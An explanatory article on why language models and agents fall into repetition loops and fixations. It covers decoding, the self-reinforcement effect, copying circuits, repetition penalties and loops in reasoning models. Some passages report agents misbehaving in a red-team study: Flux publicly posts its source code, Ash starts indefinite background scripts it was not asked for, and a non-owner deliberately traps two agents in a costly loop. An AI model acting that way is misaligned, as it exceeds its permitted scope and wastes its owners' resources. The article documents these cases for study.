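# Self-reinforcing loops and fixations in long-running AI agents

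## What loops and fixations are, and how an agent can feed on its own output

In a system built on a language model, a loop is output or action that recurs without progress on the task. In early 2026 a researcher told two AI agents, Ash and Flux, to act as relays, each replying to the other's messages in their shared chat with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word-sized units in which models process text). During it, the agents designed a coordination protocol, and Flux scheduled a background job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

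Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up this exchange in *Agents of Chaos* to test whether someone who did not own the agents could trap them in a loop. It cost little, since it used only 60,000 tokens over nine days. But after the first instruction, nobody had to prompt the agents again, because each reply served as the prompt for the next.

In a fixation, which is closely related to a loop, an agent persistently pursues one belief, subgoal or theme despite evidence or instructions against it. Both depend on the model receiving its own output as input.

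### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step the model processes its context, meaning all the text it can read when it produces its next piece of output. It turns that text into hidden states, vectors of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer of the network. From the final hidden state it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

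$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}, \qquad \text{or in short} \qquad p_i \propto \exp(z_i/T).$$

$T$ is the temperature, which controls how randomly the software draws the next token from these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The rows below use the same scores at different temperatures.

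| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.79 |

The last column shows entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the standard formula, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. An entropy of zero means that one outcome is certain. Four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits, so at temperature 2 the toy agent is close to choosing uniformly at random.

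The top row shows greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. (Putting $T = 0$ into the formula would mean dividing by zero, so in practice the software picks the token with the highest score.) With the same model and context, greedy decoding gives the same text every time. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) advises against it for large models because the text tends to be generic and repetitive.

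The chosen token then joins the context, and the model computes its next set of probabilities from the longer text. After a few hundred steps, much of that text may be the model's own writing. During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, it always receives the correct preceding words, whatever it would have guessed itself. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. In use, the model receives its own guesses instead, so an odd choice at step 50 is part of the text at step 51. Self-conditioning is the general name for this influence of a model's earlier output, including its errors, on what it writes next. The best-measured case is the self-reinforcement effect, in which each repetition of a text in the context raises the probability of another repetition.

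Nothing in the formula penalizes repetition. Aboulalaâ points out that a high probability marks a continuation as typical, not as correct. After five copies of a sentence, a sixth is fairly typical. The model stops when it produces a special end marker. Mathematicians have proved that the usual families of models eventually produce this marker, with probability one, if the software samples from the full set of probabilities, but there is no upper limit on how long this can take. Under greedy decoding, the model never produces the marker if some other token always scores higher.

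### The agent cycle

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Every agent therefore runs in a loop in the programming sense, and a healthy one makes progress on each pass.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a final message to the user, which ends the turn. After a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The old prompt stays intact at the front of the new one, which saves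 computation.

The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its history and determines when it stops. In the Codex cycle as Bolin describes it, the harness normally uses the model's own output to determine when to stop. The cycle continues as long as the model keeps requesting tools, and the model generates each new request with its earlier ones still in the context.

That history cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. According to Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026), tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning fill it up. As the limit approaches, many harnesses replace the full history with a memory summary, a shortened record of earlier work. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command to make the model write a summary, which became the new input. Codex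 now does this automatically, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that users cannot inspect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, continues with a summary and the five files it accessed most recently. An agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. Anthropic describes an agent playing Pokémon that kept training tallies this way over more than a thousand game steps.

Summaries and notes make long tasks possible, but they also mean that the model's own account of events, including any mistakes in it, can outlast the original record.

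An agent's output can also come back to it through the outside world. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, Flux saw its own chat messages, tagged with its own user ID, and treated them as the work of a second copy of itself. It started posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Flux took about six minutes to resolve the confusion and end the conversation.

### When a loop deserves to be called an attractor

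People often describe a repetitive model as stuck in an attractor. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of rules applied over and over, and it means much more than repetition.

Repeatedly squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.43, and the sequence approaches 0. Zero is a fixed point because squaring it changes nothing. Every starting number between −1 and 1 leads to 0, and that range is called zero's basin. The number 1 is also a fixed point, but it does not attract nearby numbers: repeated squaring takes 1.01 towards infinity and 0.99 towards 0. A process can stay at a point like 1 indefinitely, yet a small disturbance will make it leave permanently.

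A different rule is to take the size of the number, add 1, halve the result and flip the original sign. Starting from 5, this gives −3, 2, −1.5, 1.25, −1.125 and so on. The sequence approaches a two-step cycle between 1 and −1, whose basin contains every number except zero, which has no sign to flip.

An attractor is a state or cycle that a process tends to reach from many starting points and to return to when disturbed. Evidence for an attractor should therefore include many runs that start differently but end in the same state or cycle, and runs that return to it after a disturbance, neither of which can be shown by a single transcript that ends in repetition.

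*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes reasonably close to both. Eight models of the GPT-4o generation paraphrased a thousand English sentences for 15 rounds, each time working from the previous version. The paraphrases alternated between two similar forms instead of moving to ever newer wordings. The study measured this by averaging the similarity between each version and the one two steps earlier, where 1 means identical. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. "The same place" here means the same kind of cycle, since each sentence had its own pair of wordings.

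The researchers also tried to disrupt the cycle. In a test on longer passages, changing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms and to 0.62 with swapped words. Raising the temperature weakened the cycle but did not break it until the text turned into nonsense. Switching between models at random did not break it either. However, one feature of the design favoured convergence, because at each round the researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the cycle.

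The paraphrasing models also saw only the latest version, whereas an agent usually accumulates a history. Kaplanski (2026) studied loops with an accumulating history in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, letting GPT-4o-mini extend its own text for 30 steps and inserting outside passages partway through. Randomness alone caused two runs from the same prompt, without insertions, to end in different clusters of text about 35% of the time. Anyone testing whether an intervention changes a loop's course therefore needs to compare it with an undisturbed run from the same prompt.

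The harness mattered as much as the dose. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens left the run outside its original cluster in about 36% of cases. When it kept everything, the figure passed 50% at about that dose and levelled off at 75–80% by 1,500 tokens. A short-memory loop can therefore look as if it has recovered when the harness has only deleted the disturbance. Kaplanski treats stability as a joint property of the model and its memory rules, and does not claim to have found attractors in the classical sense. That caution seems right for agents generally. The term "attractor" fits the paraphrase cycles fairly well, but a log from a deployed agent is not enough on its own to justify using it.

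### Five forms, and the repetition that is just work

It helps to sort loops and fixations by what repeats.

| What repeats | How it appears |
|---|---|
| Exact text | The same sentence or paragraph again, word for word |
| Ideas | Rumination: the same considerations in different words, such as a fifth check of a sum that was right the first time |
| Actions | The same tool call, a short cycle of calls, or two agents passing work back and forth |
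| Beliefs or goals | Fixation on a claim or subgoal after the evidence or the instructions have moved on |
| Themes | Conversations that end up on the same subject or in the same mood, whatever they began with |

The forms overlap: Flux's belief in a twin, for example, led to a series of actions while it lasted. They also have to be detected in different ways, because a program that compares text will catch a repeated sentence but miss rumination. A fixation may show no obvious repetition, as when an agent tries twenty different repairs for a fault that does not exist.

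Plenty of repetition is useful. A program polls a server repeatedly because the response may change, and retries after a network timeout because the fault may have passed. Retrying a request that the server refused for lack of permission won't help unless somebody has changed the permission. Before the relay experiment, Shapira and colleagues had Ash check its file system until it found no new changes. Ash found one modified file, waited about three minutes at lengthening intervals, declared the system stable and stopped. Each check could have turned out differently, and the task had a stopping condition.

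In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that loops are normal in agents. They call a loop a failure when a feedback path can keep triggering costly actions, or keep enlarging the stored history, with no effective bound. One open-source project they examined calls a model again whenever its last reply asked for a web search, and adds each request to the history. The code sets no limit on calls or time, so only the model's output can end the process.

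An agent limited to 50 turns can use all 50 without making progress. Hou and colleagues exclude this kind of failure because nobody can identify it from the source code. Conversely, a monitor with no end date may be what its owner wants. Ash's next assignment fell between these two cases. The researcher asked it to write a timestamp into a file and then watch that file for staleness, so that checking the file would also change it. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition, announced that setup was complete and moved on. It never asked whether anyone wanted permanent monitoring.

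Agents can also appear to be stuck in a loop when a person is keeping the exchange going. The relay experiment grew out of an earlier scare in which the agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and a panicked owner took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more.

### Feedback within a run and across training runs

In all of these cases the feedback runs through the context, which changes while the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, stay fixed. Clearing the context therefore removes the feedback, except for whatever the agent has saved elsewhere, which can be a lot. For example, OpenClaw, the open-source framework on which Ash and Flux ran, inserts an agent's instruction files into its context on every turn and lets the agent edit them, so the feedback can survive a restart.

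Rewarding an output during training changes the weights so that similar outputs become more probable in later runs, and developers may reuse one model's text to train another. A habit formed this way can appear in a fresh run with nothing in the context to prompt it. A rough way to find the source of an agent's repetition is therefore to rerun the task several times from a clean state, without the saved notes. If the repetition disappears, the old context was probably sustaining it. If it keeps coming back, the cause is more likely the weights, the harness or the task.

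## Why repeated text makes further repetition more likely

In 2019, a common way to generate text was to search for the continuation with the highest probability. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, while beam search extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019) showed that both work badly for open-ended writing. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-2 was given the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, it credited a study to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then kept repeating the university's name.

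Researchers generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and counted how many ended in a loop, meaning a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times.

| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling from the full set of probabilities | 0.22% | 22.7 |
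| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Human writing has much higher perplexity than text generated by greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of language itself, since people avoid stating the obvious. They doubt that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem.

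Sampling from the full set of probabilities got rid of the loops, but the text was incoherent. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and although each is very unlikely, together they come up fairly often. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, cuts them off. At each step the software finds the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold $p$:

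$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x \mid \text{context}) \ge p.$$

Nucleus sampling then discards every token outside the nucleus, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from them. The customer-support agent from the previous section had probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 at temperature 1. With $p = 0.9$, the nucleus contains the top three tokens, which total 0.981, so the agent can no longer deny the request. The nucleus grows when many continuations are plausible and shrinks when few are.

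The shrinking of the nucleus is also a weakness. If one token has a probability of 0.96 and $p$ is 0.95, the nucleus contains only that token, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Repetition pushes probabilities towards this situation. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* reports that a phrase's probability rose each time it recurred, and that this held for most phrases tested, including random ones.

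### How each copy strengthens the next

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect systematically and named it the self-reinforcement effect. They used a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. They repeated each of 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens up to 100 times. They then fed each result to the model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

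Let $p_{n,l}$ be the probability of the $l$-th token of a sentence when $n$ complete copies of the sentence already stand before it, and let $L$ be the number of tokens in the sentence. Xu and colleagues tracked three quantities:

- Average token probability is the mean of $p_{n,l}$ over the sentence, $\frac{1}{L}\sum_l p_{n,l}$.
- The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens with $p_{n,l} > p_{0,l}$, meaning that they are more probable than they were in the first copy.
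- The winner rate is the share of tokens that have become more probable and are also the model's top choice.

Suppose the three words of "I love oranges" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.01 at first, and 0.04, 0.60 and 0.30 after one copy. The average has risen from about 0.05 to 0.31, and two of the three words have become more probable. "Love" is now the model's top choice, and if "oranges" is not, the winner rate is one third. The winner rate matters most for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, however small its lead. Greedy decoding would always pick a repeated token with a probability of 0.4 over a runner-up with 0.35, whereas sampling would pick it only 40% of the time.

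A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, even in the random strings. All three measures rose with further copies and then levelled off. They rose faster and reached higher levels for real sentences than for random strings. When the researchers sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the most likely sentences again showed the strongest reinforcement. Greedy decoding is therefore especially prone to loops, because it picks likely sentences, which repetition strengthens most.

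The researchers inserted the copies by hand, so the experiment separates the effect of the context from whatever first made the model repeat itself. The probabilities rose in the same way when the model produced a loop by itself, repeating a sentence about the location of a lunar crater.

### What rising odds do to a loop

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that the probability of repetition rises. Suppose a model has just repeated a sentence, and its chance of repeating it again stays at 0.9 each time. The chance of at least 20 further repeats is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, and the chance of at least 100 is about 0.003%, so the loop would be a nuisance but would soon end.

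Now suppose that the chance of escape starts at the same 0.1 but halves with every repeat. The chance of 20 further repeats is

$$\prod_{k=0}^{19}\left(1-\frac{0.1}{2^k}\right) \approx 0.81.$$

The chance of 100 repeats is also about 81%, because by then the chance of escaping the loop is close to zero. Nearly nine in ten of the runs that escape do so within the first three repeats.

Real loops fall between these two cases. Xu and colleagues found that the probabilities level off, so sampling usually leaves some chance of escape. If that chance settled at 1% per sentence, the loop would last for another 100 sentences on average. A ten-token sentence has a 90% chance of exact repetition only if each token has a probability of about 0.99, so longer sentences offer more chances to escape when the software samples. With greedy decoding, a winner rate of 100% makes the next copy certain.

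### Where the copying comes from

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In Wikitext-103, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before, so the model cannot have learned to loop by imitating such repeats. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training objective, in subtler repetition in the training data, and in particular parts of the network.

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) blamed repetition on the training objective. Standard training rewards a model for giving the correct next token a high probability, but takes little account of which token ranks first or what happens when the model continues from its own output. In their tests, a standard model's top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word.

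Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argued that the training data matters more. Ordinary writing is full of useful repetition, such as names, technical terms and set phrases. The researchers divided text from each of five sources, including Wikipedia, legal opinions and scientific papers, into six equal parts by how often word pairs recurred, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.

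This correlation could have other causes, so the researchers also intervened in training. Their method, repetition dropout, randomly hides repeated phrases from the model's attention, so the model must predict the next word without them. On Wikitext-103, the share of word pairs that repeated earlier pairs in greedy output fell from 47% to 10%, compared with 4% in human text. Hiding the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 38%. The model still trained on the standard objective, so that objective alone cannot explain the loops. However, the model became worse at predicting ordinary writing, with perplexity on real text rising from 22 to 28.

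This suggests that copying is useful. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs and found that about half served a grammatical purpose, a quarter were related to the text's theme, and a quarter occurred because there was no alternative wording. When they hid the earlier occurrences from a trained GPT-2, only its predictions of theme words became noticeably worse. For example, an article about a general named Gaara will mention Gaara again, so a model that can copy the name predicts the article better.

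Two kinds of component in the network seem to do much of the copying. Researchers first focused on attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens. One type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it. After "I love oranges. I love", it retrieves "oranges". This helps with in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

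The others are repetition neurons, which Hiraoka and Inui identified in *Repetition Neurons* (2024) by comparing the network's activity before and after a loop began. They averaged each neuron's activation over the 30 tokens before the onset, $a_n$, and over the 30 tokens from the onset, $\bar{a}_n$, then chose the neurons with the largest difference, $\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n$, as candidates. The final layer contained the most, with a second, smaller peak in the middle of the network. The neurons' activity grew as a loop went on.

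To test whether these neurons cause repetition, Hiraoka and Inui switched them off once texts had begun to loop. This cut the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, more than switching off random neurons did. Forcing the neurons on made models loop in texts that had been free of repetition. In one case the model finished its current sentence and then started copying text from before the intervention. Forcing random neurons on also caused many loops, though fewer, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the network, regardless of which neurons are changed. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of the repetition to these neurons and leave the rest unexplained.

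*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) found that activating a repetition feature (a pattern of activity spread over many neurons) made GPT-2 small much more repetitive. The larger Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B were less sensitive.

### What it costs to switch the copying off

If copying supports both loops and in-context learning, removing it should damage both. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). They gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to classify a new one. In one task, strings with a pattern, such as XHXH, had the label "Foo", and strings without one, such as ZEWF, had the label "Bar". The table shows the fall in the share of patterned items that the model labelled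 correctly, across five such tasks.

| Parts switched off | Fall in correct answers on patterned items |
|---|---|
| 3% of attention heads, chosen as the strongest induction heads | 53–77 percentage points |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers | 38–68 points |
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle fifth | 2–7 points |

Switching off the induction heads sharply reduced loops in a separate set of 100 repetitive texts, and switching off the late neurons reduced them by up to 40%, but either change would ruin in-context learning. The middle neurons are a much better target, since switching them off also reduced loops and did little harm to performance on the classification tasks. In translation tests, switching off the middle neurons lowered BLEU, a score for similarity to a reference translation, by less than one point, while switching off the late neurons lowered it by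 about 4 to 12 points.

The evidence that induction heads cause repetition is weaker than their reputation suggests. Disabling random heads also reduced loops somewhat, and disabling more than the top 3% of induction heads brought some of the repetition back. Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce the copying. Disabling both damaged pattern recognition the most, which fits this proposal but also fits two mechanisms working in parallel.

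A loop may also begin through one mechanism and continue through another. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open research model, the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82% of them led to loops. They then produced the same loops by putting two copies of the repeating phrase into the prompt. In loops that followed ordinary text, the model's confidence was high from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little. In the prompted loops, its confidence began low and rose sharply around the second cycle, and a few heads contributed most. Two of those heads also became active in the ordinary loops, but only once two copies of the phrase had accumulated. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the early repetitions in an ordinary loop trigger the copying mechanism. This explanation is plausible, but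 they did not test it by switching heads off, so the evidence is only correlational.

In their sampling tests, one prompt contained repeated copies of a line advertising a film download. The model continued the loop at nucleus sampling thresholds of 0.2, 0.6 and even 1, which means sampling from the full set of probabilities. Consistent with the weakness described above, nucleus sampling was much less effective across the data once several cycles were already in the context, so it is better at preventing loops than at ending them.

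These explanations are mostly compatible. Models learn to copy because ordinary writing repeats itself, attention heads and neurons carry out the copying, and generation methods that favour likely text give them something to copy. The evidence for the data explanation comes from interventions during training, while the evidence for heads and neurons comes from switching them off in a finished model. Neither explanation accounts for every loop. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another proposal, that models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain and have no plausible continuation. That could explain how some loops start, whereas the self-reinforcement effect mainly explains why they last.

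### Penalizing tokens during generation

The simplest remedy leaves the model alone and lowers the scores of tokens that it has already produced. *CTRL* (2019), which introduced a language model of that name, divides the score of every such token by a penalty factor $\theta$ of about 1.2. This has an awkward flaw, because dividing a negative score by 1.2 brings it closer to zero and so makes the token more likely. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) corrects for the sign:

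$$z'_v = \begin{cases} z_v/\theta & \text{if } z_v > 0 \\ z_v \cdot \theta & \text{if } z_v < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{for every token } v \text{ generated so far.}$$

In the customer-support example, "look up order" has a score of 2.5. If the agent has already used that token, a factor of 1.2 lowers its score to 2.08 and its probability from 64% to 54%. The corrected formula would lower the score of "deny request" from −1.0 to −1.2, while the original formula would raise it to −0.83.

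The penalty is the same whether a token has appeared once or fifty times. The frequency and presence penalties in OpenAI's programming interface work by subtraction instead:

$$z'_v = z_v - \alpha \cdot \text{count}(v) - \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ has appeared}].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the frequency penalty, which grows with every use, and $\beta$ sets the presence penalty, which applies once. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0$, five uses of "look up order" would bring its score down to 1.0, below the 1.35 of "escalate case".

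Neither formula distinguishes a loop from ordinary use of a common token. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) found in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that a high repetition penalty keeps a model from using spaces and full stops properly. The frequency penalty fails in long texts because the counts of essential tokens grow until the penalty effectively bans them. It can also create a new kind of loop, in which the model repeats one token until the penalty becomes too high, then repeats another. Agents are especially exposed to these side effects because their tool calls have to reuse the same brackets, file names and commands.

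Ginart and colleagues designed a penalty that targets repeated sequences instead of single tokens. At each step, software based on a standard compression method calculates how many bits it would take to encode each possible next token, given the last 512 tokens. A token that continues an earlier sequence takes fewer bits than an unseen one. The method adds a fraction of this number to the token's score, which makes the model relatively less likely to continue a long and recent match. The effect fades with distance and disappears once the earlier text is outside the 512-token window. On science and mathematics questions, the method brought severe repetition close to zero in two open models without lowering their accuracy. With ordinary repetition penalties, up to about 4% of answers still degenerated at low temperatures. The researchers acknowledge that their method could interfere with requests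 for deliberate repetition, such as writing the letter "a" a hundred times.

### Training a model against repetition

Unlikelihood training changes the model itself. Standard training lowers the loss $-\log p(x_t)$ by making the correct next token $x_t$ more probable. Welleck and colleagues added a term that makes a set of unwanted tokens $C$ less probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

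The set $C$ contains every earlier token in the context except the correct next one. With $\alpha = 1$ and natural logarithms, an unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 0.1. A sequence-level version has the model write its own continuation during training and applies the extra term to tokens in repeated phrases. This lets training cover the model's own loops, which are absent from human text.

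The two versions together reduced the share of repeated four-word phrases in greedy output from 44% to 6%, compared with 0.6% in human text. The sequence-level stage needed only 1,500 training updates. But the token-level term penalizes earlier words even where repeating them would be reasonable. Unlikelihood training also didn't remove the self-reinforcement effect. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to models trained this way, each copy still raised the probability of another.

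Their own method, DITTO, attacks that effect directly. It takes a sentence from the training text, repeats it until it fills the model's maximum input of 1,536 tokens, and trains the model to give each token a lower probability in every successive copy. For the $l$-th token of copy $n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{n,l} = -\log\bigl(1 - \lvert p_{n,l} - \lambda\, p^{*}_{n-1,l} \rvert\bigr).$$

The asterisk means training treats the earlier probability as a fixed target. The loss is lowest when each probability is $\lambda$ times the one before, so with $\lambda = 0.5$, a token with probability 0.8 in one copy should have probability 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the third. Half the updates still use ordinary text, which preserves the model's ability to repeat names and terms.

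Xu and colleagues compared the methods on Wikipedia text with greedy decoding. The last column shows MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing that ranges from 0 to 1.

| Training | Repeated four-word phrases | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, both versions | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
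| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

Unlikelihood training removed more repetition than DITTO, but the text it produced often had little to do with the prompt. DITTO gave better text and better predictions, and it made the probability of another copy fall quickly as copies accumulated. Its output still had twenty times as many repeated phrases as human writing. When Li and colleagues tested DITTO in their own setup, it lowered the share of repeated word pairs only from 47% to 44%.

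The length of the training examples also mattered. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on repetitive passages of at most 150 tokens, the self-reinforcement effect disappeared in short texts but gradually returned in longer ones. A safeguard that works in a short test may therefore fail when an agent runs for a long time.

### How far current models still repeat themselves

Most of these percentages come from small or old models, many of them trained only to predict text, so they are weak evidence of how often a current chat model loops. However, Li and colleagues found that repetition in Meta's OPT models fell steeply with size only up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model was still highly repetitive.

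Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of requests and good answers, made a larger difference. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters repeated 48% of its word pairs before tuning and 15% after tuning on Alpaca, a dataset with little repetition. Tuning on requests and answers built from Wikipedia text, which is more repetitive, raised the figure to 54%. The benefit seems to come more from the content of the examples than from the question-and-answer format.

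Ginart and colleagues reported that by 2025 leading chat models largely no longer needed a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding, but still occasionally fell into severe repetition in everyday use, including in the coding tool Cursor. The problem was more persistent in open reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ needed temperatures of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid it.

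## Why reasoning models go round in circles

Reasoning models write long chains of steps with a lot of useful repetition. They restate the question, check a sum, or drop a failed approach and start again. Each of these moves returns to something already in the text, so it can also become part of a loop.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often this happens in nine open reasoning models, using the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per response and no repetition penalty. A response counted as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. A looser test, with 10-token sequences appearing 10 times, flagged 49% of the responses from Alibaba's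 QwQ-32B instead of 4%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the solution needed repeatedly.

All nine models looped under greedy decoding, and they looped less as the temperature rose. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a much smaller model than QwQ-32B, was distilled from it, meaning that it was trained to predict text QwQ-32B had written. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, and QwQ-32B in only 4%. If the smaller model had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly, it would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that the extra loops come from errors in what it learned.

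Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. For each model, the researchers ranked the problems by its accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeatedly writing that they would now present it, which they had more opportunities to do on easy problems.

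### When the next step is hard and going back is easy

In one AIME problem, the letters A to L are randomly divided into six pairs, each pair is sorted into a two-letter word, and the solver must find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly wrote that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. To get further, it needed to see that the last word can contain G only if no pair consists of two letters from H to L.

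The researchers cut the text just before the final loop began and let each model continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for the key insights. GPT-5 found at least one key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only one of the student's.

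A short derivation shows how a student can end up like this. Suppose that, at some point in a solution, the teacher goes back with probability $p$ and takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$. Going back looks the same in every problem, but the correct step is a different one of $n$ equally common steps, depending on the problem. If the student cannot tell which situation it is in, it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for going back and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for the forward steps. Its average training loss is then

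$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i, \qquad \text{with } q_0 + q_1 + \dots + q_n = 1.$$

At the minimum, the ratio of weight to probability is the same for every option, so $p/q_0 = \frac{1-p}{n}/q_i$. Since both the weights and the probabilities add up to 1, this gives

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the teacher moves forward 70% of the time. The student also gives moving forward a total probability of 0.7, but splits it among five options, so each gets 0.14, while going back gets 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the single most likely option, so it always goes back. With $p = 0.3$, this happens whenever the student confuses three or more forward steps.

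Temperature changes the odds. Dividing the scores by $T$ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$P_T(\text{go back}) = \frac{0.3^{1/T}}{0.3^{1/T} + 5 \times 0.14^{1/T}}.$$

| Temperature | Probability of going back | Average number of returns before a forward step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | no end |

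This calculation assumes that the student looks only at its current position, whereas a real model can read its whole history. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained a small language model (85 million parameters) on a maze. A start point leads to a hub, and five separate paths lead from the hub, each to its own end point. The model reads the name of the goal and a list of the connections, whose labels change every time, and then writes out a walk. The only hard decision is which path to take at the hub, since every other point has one way forward. The two million training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

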